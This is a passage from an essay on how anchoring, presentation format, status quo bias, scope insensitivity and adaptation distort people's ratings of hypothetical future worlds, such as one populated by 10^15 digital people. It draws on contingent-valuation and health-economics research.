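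Ruthenis's criterion uses ranks, which should be safer because m cancels out when one person compares two worlds. The experiments partly support this. When people ranked the unpleasant sound among ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk, the anchor had no detectable effect on where they placed it. The anchor also did not clearly change how many of 44 people preferred the sound to having a finger squeezed in a vice.

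But Ariely and colleagues also had 59 people choose between drinking a mixture of Gatorade and vinegar and listening to the sound. To avoid the drink, people would listen for up to 82 seconds on average if the first question mentioned one minute of sound, and up to 162 seconds if it mentioned three minutes. An anchor can therefore change how people trade one strange experience against another, and might also change how they rank two strange worlds.

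### Rating worlds alone or side by side

A rater sees one option in separate evaluation and two or more together in joint evaluation. The psychologist Christopher Hsee proposed that some features are hard to judge without a comparison, so they count for more when the options appear side by side. In one of his experiments, people set salaries for two programmers. One had written 70 programs in a special language and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 and had an average of 4.9.

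Wong and Feldman repeated this experiment too. Among people who saw only one candidate, those who saw the one with high grades offered about $10,000 more than those who saw the experienced one. When people saw both, the gap fell to about $1,000, too small to distinguish from chance. Almost all of the change came from higher offers to the experienced candidate, presumably because few people know that 70 programs is a lot until they compare it with the other candidate's 10. Hsee had found a larger gap when people saw only one candidate. When people saw both, they had offered more to the experienced candidate, but the difference was not statistically significant.

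Moral judgements show the same pattern. In *The Closing-the-Gap Effect*, Habib, Hardisty and colleagues (2024) asked people how much of a possible £100 lottery prize they would give to two charities, one close to its fundraising goal and one far from it. When people saw both charities together, they allocated an average of £65 to the one far from its goal and £35 to the other. When they saw only one charity, the averages were £56 and £51.

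In *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, Lemli and Landy (2025) asked people how ethical it was to fund treatments for a fictional cancer. In each pair of programmes, one saved more patients and the other spared patients a painful symptom. People who saw the programmes together rated the one that saved more patients as more ethical, while those who saw them one after another rated the two about equally. Roughly half the recruits failed a comprehension check, but including them gave substantially the same results.

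The type of question also changed people's judgements. In another of Lemli and Landy's experiments, 138 students judged the programmes twice, about two weeks apart. In one session they chose between programmes or rated them, and in the other they filled in a missing survival rate to make the two programmes equally ethical. They favoured the more effective programme 44 per cent of the time when choosing or rating, but their answers implied a preference for it 59 per cent of the time when filling in the rate. Lemli and Landy note that their findings mainly apply to novel treatments, since people judge more consistently when they have made similar judgements many times. The findings are therefore more relevant to strange worlds, which hardly anyone has practice in judging.

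In this invented example, World B could be rated above or below World A depending only on how the worlds are presented. Raters learn who lives in each world and what share of their waking hours the inhabitants would gladly live through again. World A has humans and a share of 70 per cent, while World B has digital people and a share of 95 per cent. Anyone can react at once to who the inhabitants are, but few people know whether 70 per cent is high. Each rating is the average of a score for the inhabitants and a score for the hours. In the last row, a different group rates each world alone, and an arbitrary number shown at the start lowers World A's rating by 12 points and raises World B's by 12.

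| Presentation | World A | World B | Higher rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each world alone | (90 + 60) ÷ 2 = 75 | (40 + 66) ÷ 2 = 53 | A |
| Side by side | (90 + 30) ÷ 2 = 60 | (40 + 96) ÷ 2 = 68 | B |
| Each alone, with different anchors | 75 − 12 = 63 | 53 + 12 = 65 | B |

The recent results are less dramatic than a complete reversal like this. Changing the presentation removed a gap in Wong and Feldman's experiment and created one in Lemli and Landy's, but in neither did it turn a clear preference for one option into a clear preference for the other.

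Side-by-side rating lets raters use the second fact, which makes it look fairer, but Wong and Feldman caution that seeing options together may also create a new reference point and move people further from their own goals. The inhabitants of World B would not have World A to compare it with, so a difference that looks large side by side might matter little to them. The choice of comparison also affects the result. World B's share of 95 per cent might look disappointing next to a world with 99 per cent.

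### Preference for the way things are

Almost every survey about a possible world implicitly compares it with the present one. Bostrom and Ord define status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. They cite a study of two groups of electricity customers in California, one with much more reliable service than the other. Each group chose from the same six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with reliable service, 60 per cent chose the combination they already had and 6 per cent chose the other group's. In the group with unreliable service, the figures were 58 and 6 per cent. Some households may have had good reasons to keep their current service, such as having already adapted to power cuts, but it would be odd if such reasons explained a result this symmetrical.

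Bostrom and Ord's reversal test looks for this bias. They designed it for debates about enhancing human intelligence, but it also applies to World A:

1. Pick a feature that can vary by degrees, such as the number of people who die of cancer each year, and ask whether lowering it would make the world worse overall. Suppose a rater says that it would, because the population would grow and people would take life for granted.
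2. Ask whether raising the number would make the world better. The rater will almost certainly say no.
3. Point out what these answers imply. Today's number must be a local optimum, meaning that a small change in either direction makes things worse. Few values of any quantity are local optima, and nobody chose today's number for its good effects.
4. Ask the rater to explain the coincidence. If they can't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

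The same steps work for hunger and violence. Bostrom and Ord consider four explanations a rater might give. Evolution may have tuned a feature, as it probably did the ratio of heart size to body size, but evolution selects for reproduction rather than happiness. The change may be expensive, although redesigning pensions, for example, has one-time costs and lasting benefits. It may carry unknown risks, but also unknown benefits. Finally, some people think there is no moral reason to create new people with better lives. This last explanation is a weak objection to curing cancer, which helps people who already exist.

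A second version, the double reversal test, addresses several of these replies at once. In it, a pollutant is about to double cancer deaths, and a permanent vaccine would halve them again. Most people would accept the vaccine. Decades later the pollutant disappears, so deaths will fall to half of today's number unless someone puts it back. Almost everyone would choose not to. They therefore prefer a world with half of today's cancer deaths, even after allowing for transition costs and unknown risks, so they have strong reason to favour the vaccine even if there had never been a pollutant.

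### When caution is reasonable

The reversal test is much weaker on World B, which differs from the present in many ways and by a large amount. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain a local optimum. Someone could want people to be somewhat calmer than they are today and still think that World B makes them too calm. Clarke (2016) argues that defenders of the status quo can meet the burden of proof in a way that Bostrom and Ord overlook, and that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they recognise.

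Uncertainty can also justify a low rating. With the earlier values of 90 for World B and 10 for World C, a change that brings World C with probability q and World B otherwise is worth 90 − 80q on average. If the present is worth 60, the change is worth less than the present only if q is above 37.5 per cent. A rater who puts q at 5 per cent and still prefers the present needs another reason.

One such reason is that people may be unable to leave World C once they are in it, whereas if they wait, they can still choose World B later. This lowers the value of q at which refusal makes sense, by an amount that depends on how much they could learn by waiting. Bostrom and Ord reply that unknown benefits count too. They imagine a tribe of Australopithecus debating whether to become as intelligent as modern humans, and doubt that its members could have foreseen literature, music or humour.

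### Checking ratings across several frames

Researchers can test for all these effects by giving randomly chosen groups different versions of the same facts. One version could describe gains and another losses. Some groups could first answer a question containing a high number, a low number or no number. Some could see a world alone and others could see it beside different worlds. If people favour World A over World B in every version, none of these frames explains the result. If the favoured world changes between versions, as it does in the table, no single version can be taken as showing what people prefer.

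Some inconsistency is noise. In Lemli and Landy's two-session experiment, between 24 and 33 per cent of responses to each pair of treatments reversed in the direction they had predicted, but 13 to 22 per cent reversed in the opposite direction. Investigators should therefore also ask some people the same version twice, to measure how much answers vary without a change of frame.

Extra versions can also help to separate status quo bias from caution. Telling raters that people could undo the change after ten years should reassure someone who fears an irreversible mistake, but needn't change the rating of someone who simply prefers what they have. Telling them that World B is already the status quo doesn't help, because both a biased rater and a cautious one might then want to keep it.

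Ruthenis's criterion would be stricter if it required a majority of people to place the world in their top p per cent in every frame. Nobody could then get a world approved by choosing the most flattering frame, but good worlds that sound bad in one frame would fail.

Averaging the versions wouldn't recover a true score. If half the raters start from 20 and half from 80, their average may be close to what a starting number of 50 would have produced, and there is no reason to think 50 is right. Leaving out the number doesn't give raters a neutral starting point either, because they must still begin somewhere. No set of frames can distinguish World B from World C, because every version would fit both.

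## Why ratings barely respond to size

A rating can change little even when the number of people or things affected changes greatly. This is called scope insensitivity. Most of the evidence for it comes from contingent valuation, a type of survey in which economists ask people what they would pay for something that nobody sells, such as a clean lake.

### The bird study

After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska in 1989, Exxon hired economists to examine whether such surveys could measure environmental damage. *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) reports one of the experiments. In 1991, recruiters in two shopping malls in Georgia gave 1,205 adults a questionnaire about migrating waterfowl that die when they land in ponds of waste oil. Wire nets over the ponds would prevent the deaths, and people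 wrote down how much they would pay for the nets. Each person read one of three versions, picked at random, in which the nets would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds.

The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 in all three groups. Statistical tests found no reliable difference. The researchers left out 29 per cent of the answers, mostly from people who gave no number or wrote zero in protest, but other ways of cleaning the data led to the same conclusion. Desvousges later recalled being surprised, because he had expected the survey to pass such a simple test.

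Elasticity measures how strongly a value responds to quantity. For the smallest and largest numbers of birds it is

e = ln(88 ÷ 80) ÷ ln(200,000 ÷ 2,000) ≈ 0.02.

An elasticity of 1 would mean people value a hundred times as many birds a hundred times as much, and an elasticity of 0 would mean the number makes no difference. Answers varied widely within each group, so the true gap could be larger than $8. The published standard deviations give a rough 95 per cent interval of −$21 to $37. But even a gap of $37 would give an elasticity of about 0.08.

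Suppose that a rater considers each life in World A and World B equally good, and that ratings respond to numbers as the answers about birds did. World A has about 8.2 billion people and World B has 10¹⁵, or about 122,000 times as many. World B's rating would then be 122,000^0.02, or about 1.3 times World A's. Similarly, ten trillion people in agony would seem only about 40 per cent worse than a million. These figures are not predictions, because nobody knows whether people treat numbers of people as they treat numbers of birds, and the study covered only a hundredfold range.

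### Why the number has so little effect

Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, list 13 explanations for results like this one and test several of them on a survey of 1,400 Norwegians. Respondents read that an oil spill would certainly hit the Lofoten Archipelago, a scenic coast in Arctic Norway, within ten years unless the country took extra precautions. They said whether they would pay a stated yearly tax to prevent it. Each person read about one of four spill sizes, ranging from 5 to 400 kilometres of soiled shoreline. After the researchers dropped about a quarter of respondents, mainly because they gave invalid reasons for their answers, the estimated value of prevention rose from 1,086 kroner a year for the smallest spill to 1,869 for the largest.

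One explanation is that people judge a mental image instead of a quantity. Someone who reads about 200,000 birds may picture a single bird with oil on its feathers, and would picture the same bird if the number were 2,000. *Frozen by stress* (Li, Liu and Li, 2019) summarises an experiment by Christopher Hsee and Yuval Rottenstreich that fits this account. People offered similar amounts to save one panda or four when the pandas were shown in a form that aroused emotion, but significantly more for four when they were shown as plain dots. A reader of World B's description probably pictures one digital person or a crowd, and would picture the same thing if the population were a thousand times smaller.

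Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch argued that people who answer these surveys are buying moral satisfaction, the good feeling of contributing to a cause. A small cause may provide as much of that feeling as a large one. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, replies that motives matter little to an economist as long as the person really would pay. That reply doesn't help with ratings of worlds, because a rating should track how good the world is, whatever the rater would pay. In the Norwegian data, allowing for charitable motives made the values respond somewhat more to the size of the spill, but the statistical tests were no clearer.

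Budgets may also limit the answers, because a household that has already committed most of its income may have little more to offer for a large programme than for a small one. But Norwegians with higher incomes were no more sensitive to size than the full sample. In *Contingent valuation*, Desvousges, Gable and colleagues (1993) describe nearly the opposite problem, that people tend to ignore their budgets and sometimes offer more than a quarter of their annual income. A rater spends no money when giving a score out of 100, but the top of the scale can act like a budget. Someone who has given 90 to a small, happy world can add at most 10 points for a larger one.

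Disbelief is a better-supported explanation. Although the Norwegian survey described the spill as certain, respondents on average put the chance of the smallest spill at 54 per cent and the chance of the largest at 27 per cent. When Lopes and Kipperberg adjusted for these beliefs, the values rose much more steeply, from 1,020 to 2,394 kroner. Carson describes a similar case in Kentucky, where people valued a plan to preserve every horse farm less than a plan to preserve 75 per cent of them, probably because they found complete preservation implausible. Readers who doubt that 10¹⁵ digital people could exist, or that they could all be content, may rate World B lower for the same reason. Readers should take the described world as given when they rate it, but they may not manage to do so.

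Finally, further increases in size may really add less value. In the survey, even 200,000 birds were only about 2 per cent of the population, so someone who cares more about the survival of the flocks than about each bird could reasonably regard all three numbers as minor. In a study of giant panda habitat by Andreas Kontoleon and Timothy Swanson, people would pay 72 cents a hectare for the first five hectares, but almost nothing for another hectare once there were 200. Lopes and Kipperberg suggest that many Norwegians consider Lofoten spoiled once any serious spill reaches it.

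People may even offer more for a part than for the whole because they like the part better or know it better, as Heberlein, Wilson and colleagues (2001) point out in *Rethinking the Scope Test as a Criterion for Validity in Contingent Valuation*. They chose test cases with this in mind, such as a well-known chain of Wisconsin lakes against all 2,300 or so lakes in two counties, and 300 wolves against 800. Someone who dislikes wolves has no reason to pay more for 800. Similarly, a rater who thinks digital people are a poor replacement for humans might prefer a smaller World B.

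A flat or falling rating is accurate if value diminishes with size, or if the rater dislikes the thing being counted. It is a mistake if the rater pictured a single scene or didn't believe the description. The ratings alone don't show which of these is the cause.

### The dispute over survey design

Carson blames bad surveys for answers that barely change with size. He lists more than 30 studies in which separate groups valued different amounts of something and gave reliably different answers. He argues that failures to find a difference tend to come from small samples, poor design, large programmes that people find less believable, or settings such as shopping malls where people give the survey little attention. He also disputes the finding that started the debate, Kahneman's claim that Toronto residents would pay only slightly more to protect fish in all of Ontario's lakes than in one small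 area. Carson read the values off Kahneman's graph and found a difference of about 50 per cent.

Carson applies the same scrutiny to the bird survey. With the most extreme answers removed, a line fitted to the data rises from about $48 for 2,000 birds to about $64 for 200,000, and the trend is statistically significant. David Schkade and John Payne had repeated the survey with about 30 people per group, who thought aloud as they answered, and found no significant effect of number. When Carson dropped the two largest answers, however, the averages rose with the number of birds, from $54 to $62 to $88. So people may not have ignored the numbers completely, but an increase of a third, or even two-thirds, is small when the number of birds rises a hundredfold.

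A statistically significant difference can therefore be far too small. In 1993 a panel of experts convened by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration recommended testing surveys of this kind for sensitivity to scope, and it later clarified that the response should be plausible in size as well as detectable. *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation* (Desvousges, Mathews and Train, 2012) reviewed the studies and concluded that only three could be used to judge whether the response was large enough. The review criticised a study by Chapman, Bishop and colleagues for showing too small an effect, and they replied in *On the adequacy of scope test results* (2016) that it had misinterpreted their study.

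Desvousges, Mathews and Train favour an adding-up test, which checks whether the value of A plus the value of B equals the value of A and B together. The bird answers show why this test is more demanding. If 2,000 birds are worth $80, a hundred programmes that each save a different 2,000 would be worth $8,000 when valued one at a time, but people offered $88 for all 200,000 at once. Diminishing value could explain part of the gap, so a fair test has to measure what B is worth to someone who already has A. Carson warns that tests of how large the response should be depend on strong extra assumptions.

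Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2015), in *An Adding-up Test on Contingent Valuations of River and Lake Quality*, ran such a test, and the survey answers failed it. Whitehead (2024), in *They doth protest too much, methinks*, argues that the data were poor, that the survey implemented the test badly and that other statistical methods don't support the result. Whitehead also admits that an earlier critique wrongly treated overlapping confidence intervals as proof that two values did not differ. When the intervals are calculated with a different method, the sum of the parts again falls inside the interval for the whole. But that interval is very wide, so this is weak evidence that the values add up.

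Financial interests complicate the dispute. Exxon paid for the bird study, and according to Whitehead, BP funded Desvousges, Mathews and Train to discredit the method after the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010. Whitehead himself consulted for the State of Florida on damages from the same spill.

Ojea and Loureiro's (2011) meta-analysis, *Identifying the scope effect on a meta-analysis of biodiversity valuation studies*, pools results from many studies and gives Carson some support. It found that values respond to the amount on offer, depending on how a survey measures the change. According to Lopes and Kipperberg's summary, values respond more when surveys describe changes in absolute numbers. A description of World B should therefore give its population, not only call it "larger" or "a hundred thousand times larger".

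*Plausible responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation* (Whitehead, 2016) treats plausibility as a matter of economic as well as statistical significance, and proposes judging it by elasticity. Lopes and Kipperberg report an elasticity of 0.27 between their smallest and largest spills, or 0.41 after correcting for disbelief, and they regard 0.2 as adequate. Their formula measures changes against the midpoint of the range, which gives higher figures than the formula used above for the birds. The table uses the bird formula throughout, measures spills by kilometres of soiled shoreline, and extends each elasticity to World B assuming that lives in both worlds are equally good.

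| Basis | Elasticity | World B's value as a multiple of World A's |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, Desvousges and colleagues | 0.02 | 1.3 |
| Oil spills, Lopes and Kipperberg | 0.12 | 4.3 |
| Oil spills, corrected for disbelief | 0.19 | 9.8 |
| Value proportional to number | 1 | 122,000 |

Carson seems to be right that well-made surveys usually detect a difference in size. But a response to size that economists consider adequate for an oil spill would still leave World B's rating thousands of times too low for anyone who thinks every life counts equally.

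### Familiar and unfamiliar sizes

People may respond to size better when they know from experience what counts as large. Carey Morewedge and colleagues found in 2009 that people were sensitive to how long a familiar stimulus lasted but not to how long an unfamiliar one did (cited in Li and colleagues' review). Most people know whether an hour is a long wait for a bus, but nobody has a similar sense of whether a million years is a long time for a civilisation of digital people, or whether 10¹⁵ is a large population for one.

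Familiarity with the general subject may not be enough to make ratings respond to size. Norwegians who had visited the Lofoten area or had seen damage from an oil spill were no more sensitive to the size of the spill than the sample as a whole. They presumably knew the coast well but had no sense of how much worse 400 soiled kilometres would be than 200. Similarly, a rater who knew one inhabitant of World B very well might still have no idea how to judge 10¹⁵ of them.

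### Showing several sizes together

The simplest remedy is joint evaluation, since raters can judge one number better when they have a second to compare it with. Kevin Boyle, one of the bird study's original researchers, notes in a foreword to its second edition that people who see only one level of damage face a harder task than shoppers, who can compare the alternatives. People tend to respond more to size when a survey shows them several levels.

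Kahneman objects that people who see several amounts just try to be consistent and give the larger amount a larger value. A survey about Mono Lake in California suggests that people can instead consider what each amount would do. Respondents valued the second of three successive rises in the water level more than the first, but they valued the third much less than either because it would topple many of the lake's famous mineral towers.

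Even when people see both a smaller and a larger amount, they may not value them in proportion to number. Li and colleagues asked 248 people for the most they would pay for five Beatles CDs and for ten. The averages were about $52 and $59, so people would pay only 13 per cent more for twice as many CDs. That may be sensible for CDs, since nobody needs ten at once and shops often discount large bundles.

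Joint evaluation is enough for Ruthenis's criterion if two worlds differ only in size, because a rater then only has to put them in the right order. When the rater also has to weigh size against quality, the order can come out wrong. Suppose a rater scores a typical life in World A at 80 and one in World B at 60. Adjusting for size with the elasticity from the bird study raises World B's score to 60 × 1.27, or about 76, which is still below World A's. But if value is proportional to the number of lives, World B is worth more than 90,000 times as much as World A.

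### Working up through intermediate sizes

An investigator could also lead raters from World A's population to World B's in steps, so that they never have to compare two very different numbers. But if raters respond weakly to the size of each step, the result will depend on how many steps there are. Five tenfold increases and 17 doublings multiply a population by roughly the same amount, but a rater who calls every increase "10 per cent better" will rate World B about 1.6 times as highly as World A after the tenfold increases and about 5 times as highly after the doublings.

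The amount people offer for something also depends on what they were asked to value before it. Kahneman and Knetsch asked people what they would pay for better rescue equipment and trained staff. Those asked this first offered $123 on average. Those who first valued a broader programme of disaster preparedness put $75 of their total towards the equipment and staff, and those who started with environmental services in general and worked down put only $14 towards them. Carson points out that economic theory predicts a fall, because people have already bought related goods before they reach the last question. Rating worlds in sequence could have a similar effect if raters feel they have already given credit for most of what is good about a large population.

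Showing raters all the sizes before the first question may help. Lopes and Kipperberg cite an experiment by Ian Bateman and colleagues in which values rose with size when respondents knew the full set of options from the start, but did so less reliably when the options were revealed one at a time. Showing the full set first makes the sequence more like joint evaluation, though raters still have to decide how much each increase is worth.

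### Rating one life and multiplying

Another remedy is to have the rater judge only how good one life in World B is. The investigator then multiplies that rating by the population, so the result is exactly proportional to population size.

This makes the rating of a single life extremely important. If it is twice as high as it should be, so is the rating of the whole world. If the rater puts a life slightly below zero when it is slightly above, they will rate an enormously valuable world as an enormous disaster. Values per unit are often unstable even for ordinary things. Metcalfe and Sen (2022), in *Sensitivity to scope of water and wastewater service valuations*, examine surveys for 18 British water companies, which used broadly the same method but produced very different values for the same service improvements.

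Multiplying also assumes an answer to a disputed ethical question. Let n be the number of people and u the value of each life, and suppose for simplicity that all the lives are equally good. Several views about the value V of a population then fit the formula

V = u · nᵃ.

On the total view, a is 1, so doubling the number of good lives makes a world twice as good. On the average view, a is 0, so only the quality of the lives matters. An intermediate view might set a at 0.5, which would make World B about 350 times as good as World A if their lives were equally good. People who see no moral reason to create new people would reject the formula altogether.

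The total view implies what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion: a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one whose members flourish. A world of 10¹⁵ people would be better than World A even if each life were only slightly more than 1/122,000 as good as a life in World A. One difficulty for the average view is that it implies that adding people in agony improves a world if everyone already there is in even greater agony.

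Most people don't seem to hold either view consistently. In *Population ethical intuitions* (2022), Lucius Caviola and colleagues found that participants preferred populations with higher total welfare and also those with higher average welfare. Some thought it better to add suffering people to a miserable world when this raised the average. Participants preferred the higher total more strongly when prompted to reflect. They also thought it good to create happy people, which counts against setting a at 0.

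In the same experiments, people gave suffering more weight than happiness, and thought that a population needs more happy than unhappy members to be good on balance. A single average score per life would hide this. To account for it, an investigator would have to count happy and unhappy people separately and ask how many happy people offset one unhappy person. If the answer were two, more than two-thirds of the people in World B would have to be happy for it to be better than nothing.

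A low elasticity could therefore reflect a considered ethical view or a failure to take in the number. To find out which, researchers could show raters what their scores imply, such as that 122,000 times as many equally good lives make a world only 27 per cent better, and ask whether they accept it. A rater who cares about average welfare may well accept it, while one who pictured a crowd without thinking about its size will probably want to change the score but may have little idea what to change it to.

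## Rating a world by experiencing it

Anyone who values a world by rating one life and multiplying has to judge that life well, and a description may not tell them enough. They might do better after living part of it. A simulated visit would give a rater that chance, in five steps:

1. Someone chooses a viewpoint, meaning one inhabitant at one time and place.
2. The rater enters, either as a tourist who keeps their own mind or as a resident who takes on the inhabitant's mind, with its emotions and tastes.
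3. The rater lives there for an hour, a year or a lifetime.
4. The rater comes home with memories of the visit, or stays.
5. The rater gives the world a score or a rank.

Nobody can run a full visit of this kind yet, but people go through something similar when they fall ill and recover. Health researchers have compared how people rate a condition from the outside, while living with it and after recovering.

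### Entering as a tourist or as a resident

A tourist in World B could watch digital people work, argue and celebrate. This would correct some of readers' guesses, such as whether the inhabitants are warm. But the tourist would not know the feeling that no human has had, just as Mary would not know red from watching other people look at it. A tourist would also see nothing wrong in World C, where the inhabitants talk and act as if they were content.

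A rater who lived in World C for a while would feel the numbness or agony that no description can show. The visit helps only if they rate the world after leaving, because during the visit they would report contentment like everyone else. They also have to remember the visit accurately. Agony would be hard to forget, but a rater who had felt nothing might remember only saying they were content.

The more of an inhabitant's mind a rater takes on, the less clear it is that the same person is doing the rating. If the two minds are very different, there may be no way to carry memories of the experience back into the rater's original mind.

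Virtual reality offers a modest version of the tourist's visit. In 2009 Ian Bateman and colleagues used it in a survey valuing changes in land use. Some people received the usual written information, and others saw the same options as computer-generated landscapes. With virtual reality, answers varied less, and the gap between the values people put on a gain and on an equal loss was smaller. Bateman and colleagues thought that people found the landscapes easier to evaluate, and so relied less on a general dislike of losses. But more consistent answers aren't necessarily more accurate, as Ariely and colleagues' experiments with unpleasant sounds showed. Emotions are also much harder to show on a screen than landscapes.

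### How patients and the public rate the same illness

Health economists rate how good life is with a condition such as blindness on a scale where full health is 1 and being dead is 0. They combine these ratings with length of life to get quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). In a time trade-off, a person says how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with the condition, and an answer of eight gives a value of 0.8. In a standard gamble, the person says what risk of death they would accept for a cure. On a visual analogue scale, they mark a point on a line between the worst and best health they can imagine.

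Researchers can ask these questions of patients, who live with the condition, or of the public, most of whom only read about it. *Mind the gap* (Peeters, 2011) includes a meta-analysis by Peeters and Stiggelbout of 30 studies comparing patients with other people. Across 40 estimates, patients gave higher values by about a fifth of a standard deviation (d = 0.20). An earlier meta-analysis of 11 studies by Dolders and colleagues found no systematic difference. Peeters and Stiggelbout suggest that newer studies may explain part of the disagreement, and that Dolders and colleagues may have introduced errors by including several results from the same study.

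Either way, the average gap is small. It was 0.05 on the 0-to-1 scale in time trade-offs, and there was no reliable gap in standard gambles. But the average mostly reflects studies in which patients, like the public, valued a written description, and in those studies the gap was small (d = 0.14). It was larger (d = 0.67) in the six estimates where patients valued their own health, which is closer to a visit. So having the illness seems to matter most when people rate the life they are leading. With only six estimates, though, the evidence is limited, and the difference was no longer significant after Peeters and Stiggelbout corrected for multiple tests.

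Patients who rate their own health may also have a different condition in mind from the one described. Brazier, Rowen and colleagues (2017), in *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation*, mention a patient with a spinal cord injury who took a question about walking to mean getting around in a wheelchair. They also point out that people in the worst health are often unable or unwilling to answer. In a Swedish survey of about 46,000 people, only 0.1 per cent reported the most severe level of mobility problems. Ratings from those who do answer can therefore make life with a severe condition look better than it is for most people who have it.

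The gap also depends on the method. *Are patients' judgments of health status really different from the general population?* (Krabbe, Tromp and colleagues, 2011) compared how 75 Dutch patients and 212 members of the public judged the same 17 health states. The groups ranked the states in nearly the same order and placed them at similar points on a visual analogue scale, but patients gave almost all of them higher values in time trade-offs. This favours Ruthenis's criterion, which uses only ranks. However, all 17 states were combinations of familiar problems such as pain and anxiety, and people may agree less on how to rank stranger lives.

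The severity of a condition and whether other people can see it also matter. *Patient and general population values for luminal and perianal fistulising Crohn's disease* found that patients valued severe bowel disease at 0.73 and the public at 0.65, while the two groups valued mild disease almost equally. For pain, the gap reverses. Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues (2005), in *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy*, expected people without pain to underestimate it because it has no clear outward sign, and found that pain patients did give it lower values than people without pain. According to Powell, Karimi and colleagues (2023), in *Hypothetical versus experienced health state valuation*, the British public similarly overestimates the effects of mobility problems and underestimates those of anxiety and depression.

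If people judge worlds in the same way, readers will exaggerate what is visibly strange about World B, such as its people's lack of human bodies. They will also tend to overlook the suffering in World C, because all of it is hidden.

### Adaptation and narrow attention

People's feelings often return towards normal after a major change, which psychologists call adaptation. *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility* (Loewenstein and Ubel, 2008) describes a study in which dialysis patients and healthy people carried handheld computers for a week and recorded their mood when the computers beeped at random times. The two groups' moods differed only slightly, although healthy people expect life on dialysis to feel much worse.

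Patients might be pretending to be happier than they are, or using the scale differently from other people. To test the first possibility, Loewenstein, Ubel and their colleagues telephoned people with Parkinson's disease and told only half of them that the call came from their clinic. Both groups reported the same satisfaction with life. To test the second, they asked people with diabetes or emphysema to rate 26 other circumstances, including dandruff, a long commute and paralysis of all four limbs. Patients used the scale as other people did, but ranked their own illness as less severe than others ranked it. The adaptation therefore seems real.

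Healthy people also tend to think about the wrong part of the experience. Kahneman (2008) argues that when sighted people are asked to value blindness, their answers measure fear, because they imagine going blind rather than the years of being blind that follow. They also forget the parts of life that blindness doesn't change. Schkade and Kahneman found a similar error in *Does Living in California Make People Happy?*, where students in California and the Midwest were equally satisfied with their lives but expected Californians to be happier. The students gave climate more weight when judging life in the other region than in their own.

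Schkade and Kahneman originally did that research, which Econlib (2010) quotes, to find out how well people could predict how a changed climate would affect future generations. They suspected that people would exaggerate the harm to those generations' happiness because they underestimate how far people adapt. Someone reading about World B could make the same mistake by imagining losing their own body, although most of World B's inhabitants may never have had a body.

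A short visit would not remove this error, because visitors spend the first hour in a new world mostly reacting to the change. Even people who have spent time in a situation can misjudge how their ratings will change. In *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?*, 44 patients with spinal cord injuries predicted that their health rating would rise by 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it rose by only 0.06. A rater who extrapolated from a pleasant first month might make just as large an error.

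Knowing that the visit will end could also change how it feels. Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues, in *Happily Hopeless* (2009), followed 71 people who had just had a colostomy or a similar operation, which diverts the bowel to a bag outside the body. Surgeons might later be able to reverse the operation for 41 of them. Patients rated their lives on a ladder from 0 (the worst possible) to 10 (the best). Over six months the average rose from 5.6 to 6.9 among those with permanent bags and fell from 5.8 to 5.3 among those with temporary ones, although both groups were equally bothered by symptoms. Only 33 people gave ratings at both the start and the end, and the groups were not randomised. Still, the study suggests that a visitor who expects to go home may never adapt as a resident would.

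Making raters forget that they are visiting could avoid this. They would have to agree beforehand to forget, and a rater sent to World C would then not know that the agony would end.

### Whether feeling fine is enough

Even an accurate report of how a life feels may not settle how good it is. Colostomy patients in Loewenstein and Ubel's research reported moods similar to other people's. But the typical patient, when imagining having ten years left, would have given up 18 months to be rid of the colostomy. Some dialysis patients would trade more than half their remaining years for working kidneys.

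Healthy people show the same split when they learn about adaptation. Loewenstein, Ubel and their colleagues asked people to recall how their feelings about past events had faded. Afterwards these people gave higher ratings to the quality of life with paraplegia or an amputated leg. But a similar exercise didn't significantly change how many years of life people would give up, or how much risk of death they would accept, to avoid such conditions. Loewenstein and Ubel conclude that people care about things that their mood doesn't reflect, including meaning, a wide range of emotions and the ability to do things they may never choose to do.

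Health economists disagree about whose values to use when rating a health condition. The official guidelines for England and Wales recommend the public's, while Sweden's benefits agency prefers those of people who have the condition. *Whom should we ask?* (Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues, 2020) reviewed the arguments in 82 articles. Supporters of patients' values argue that patients know what the condition is like and that the public overlooks how people adapt to it. Supporters of the public's values argue that patients may deny how bad their condition is, forget what full health was like or lower their expectations.

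Another argument for using the public's values is that taxpayers fund the treatment. Helgesson and colleagues reply that this concerns who should decide how to spend money, not how good life with the condition is. They cautiously favour patients' values because patients are better informed. The 30 members of the British public in Powell and colleagues' focus groups mostly agreed, and were surprised that health services rely on the guesses of people without the condition.

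The objection that people adapt to bad conditions becomes much more serious when an optimiser produces the world. In the "happy slave" example, a slave is content and even prefers slavery, but many people would still say that slavery harms the slave. Patients adapt in response to bad luck, but an optimiser could create people who adapt to anything, because this might take fewer resources than giving them freedom or good health. A rater who visited as a resident would adapt too, and would later sincerely remember being content.

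### Remembering the visit

Surgeons can reverse some colostomies, so colostomy patients also provide evidence on how people rate a condition they no longer have. Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006), in *Misremembering colostomies?*, surveyed 195 patients, of whom 100 had returned to normal bowel function, and 567 members of the public. Although they had lived with one, the former patients valued life with a colostomy much less than current patients did, and about as little as the public did.

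Smith and colleagues suggest that the former patients may have relied on a theory, shared by healthy people, about what a colostomy does to a person's life, rather than on memories of how they had felt. The study can't rule out that former patients see the condition more clearly because they have recent experience of life with and without a colostomy. But if this were the whole explanation, it would be a coincidence that their values match those of people who have never had one.

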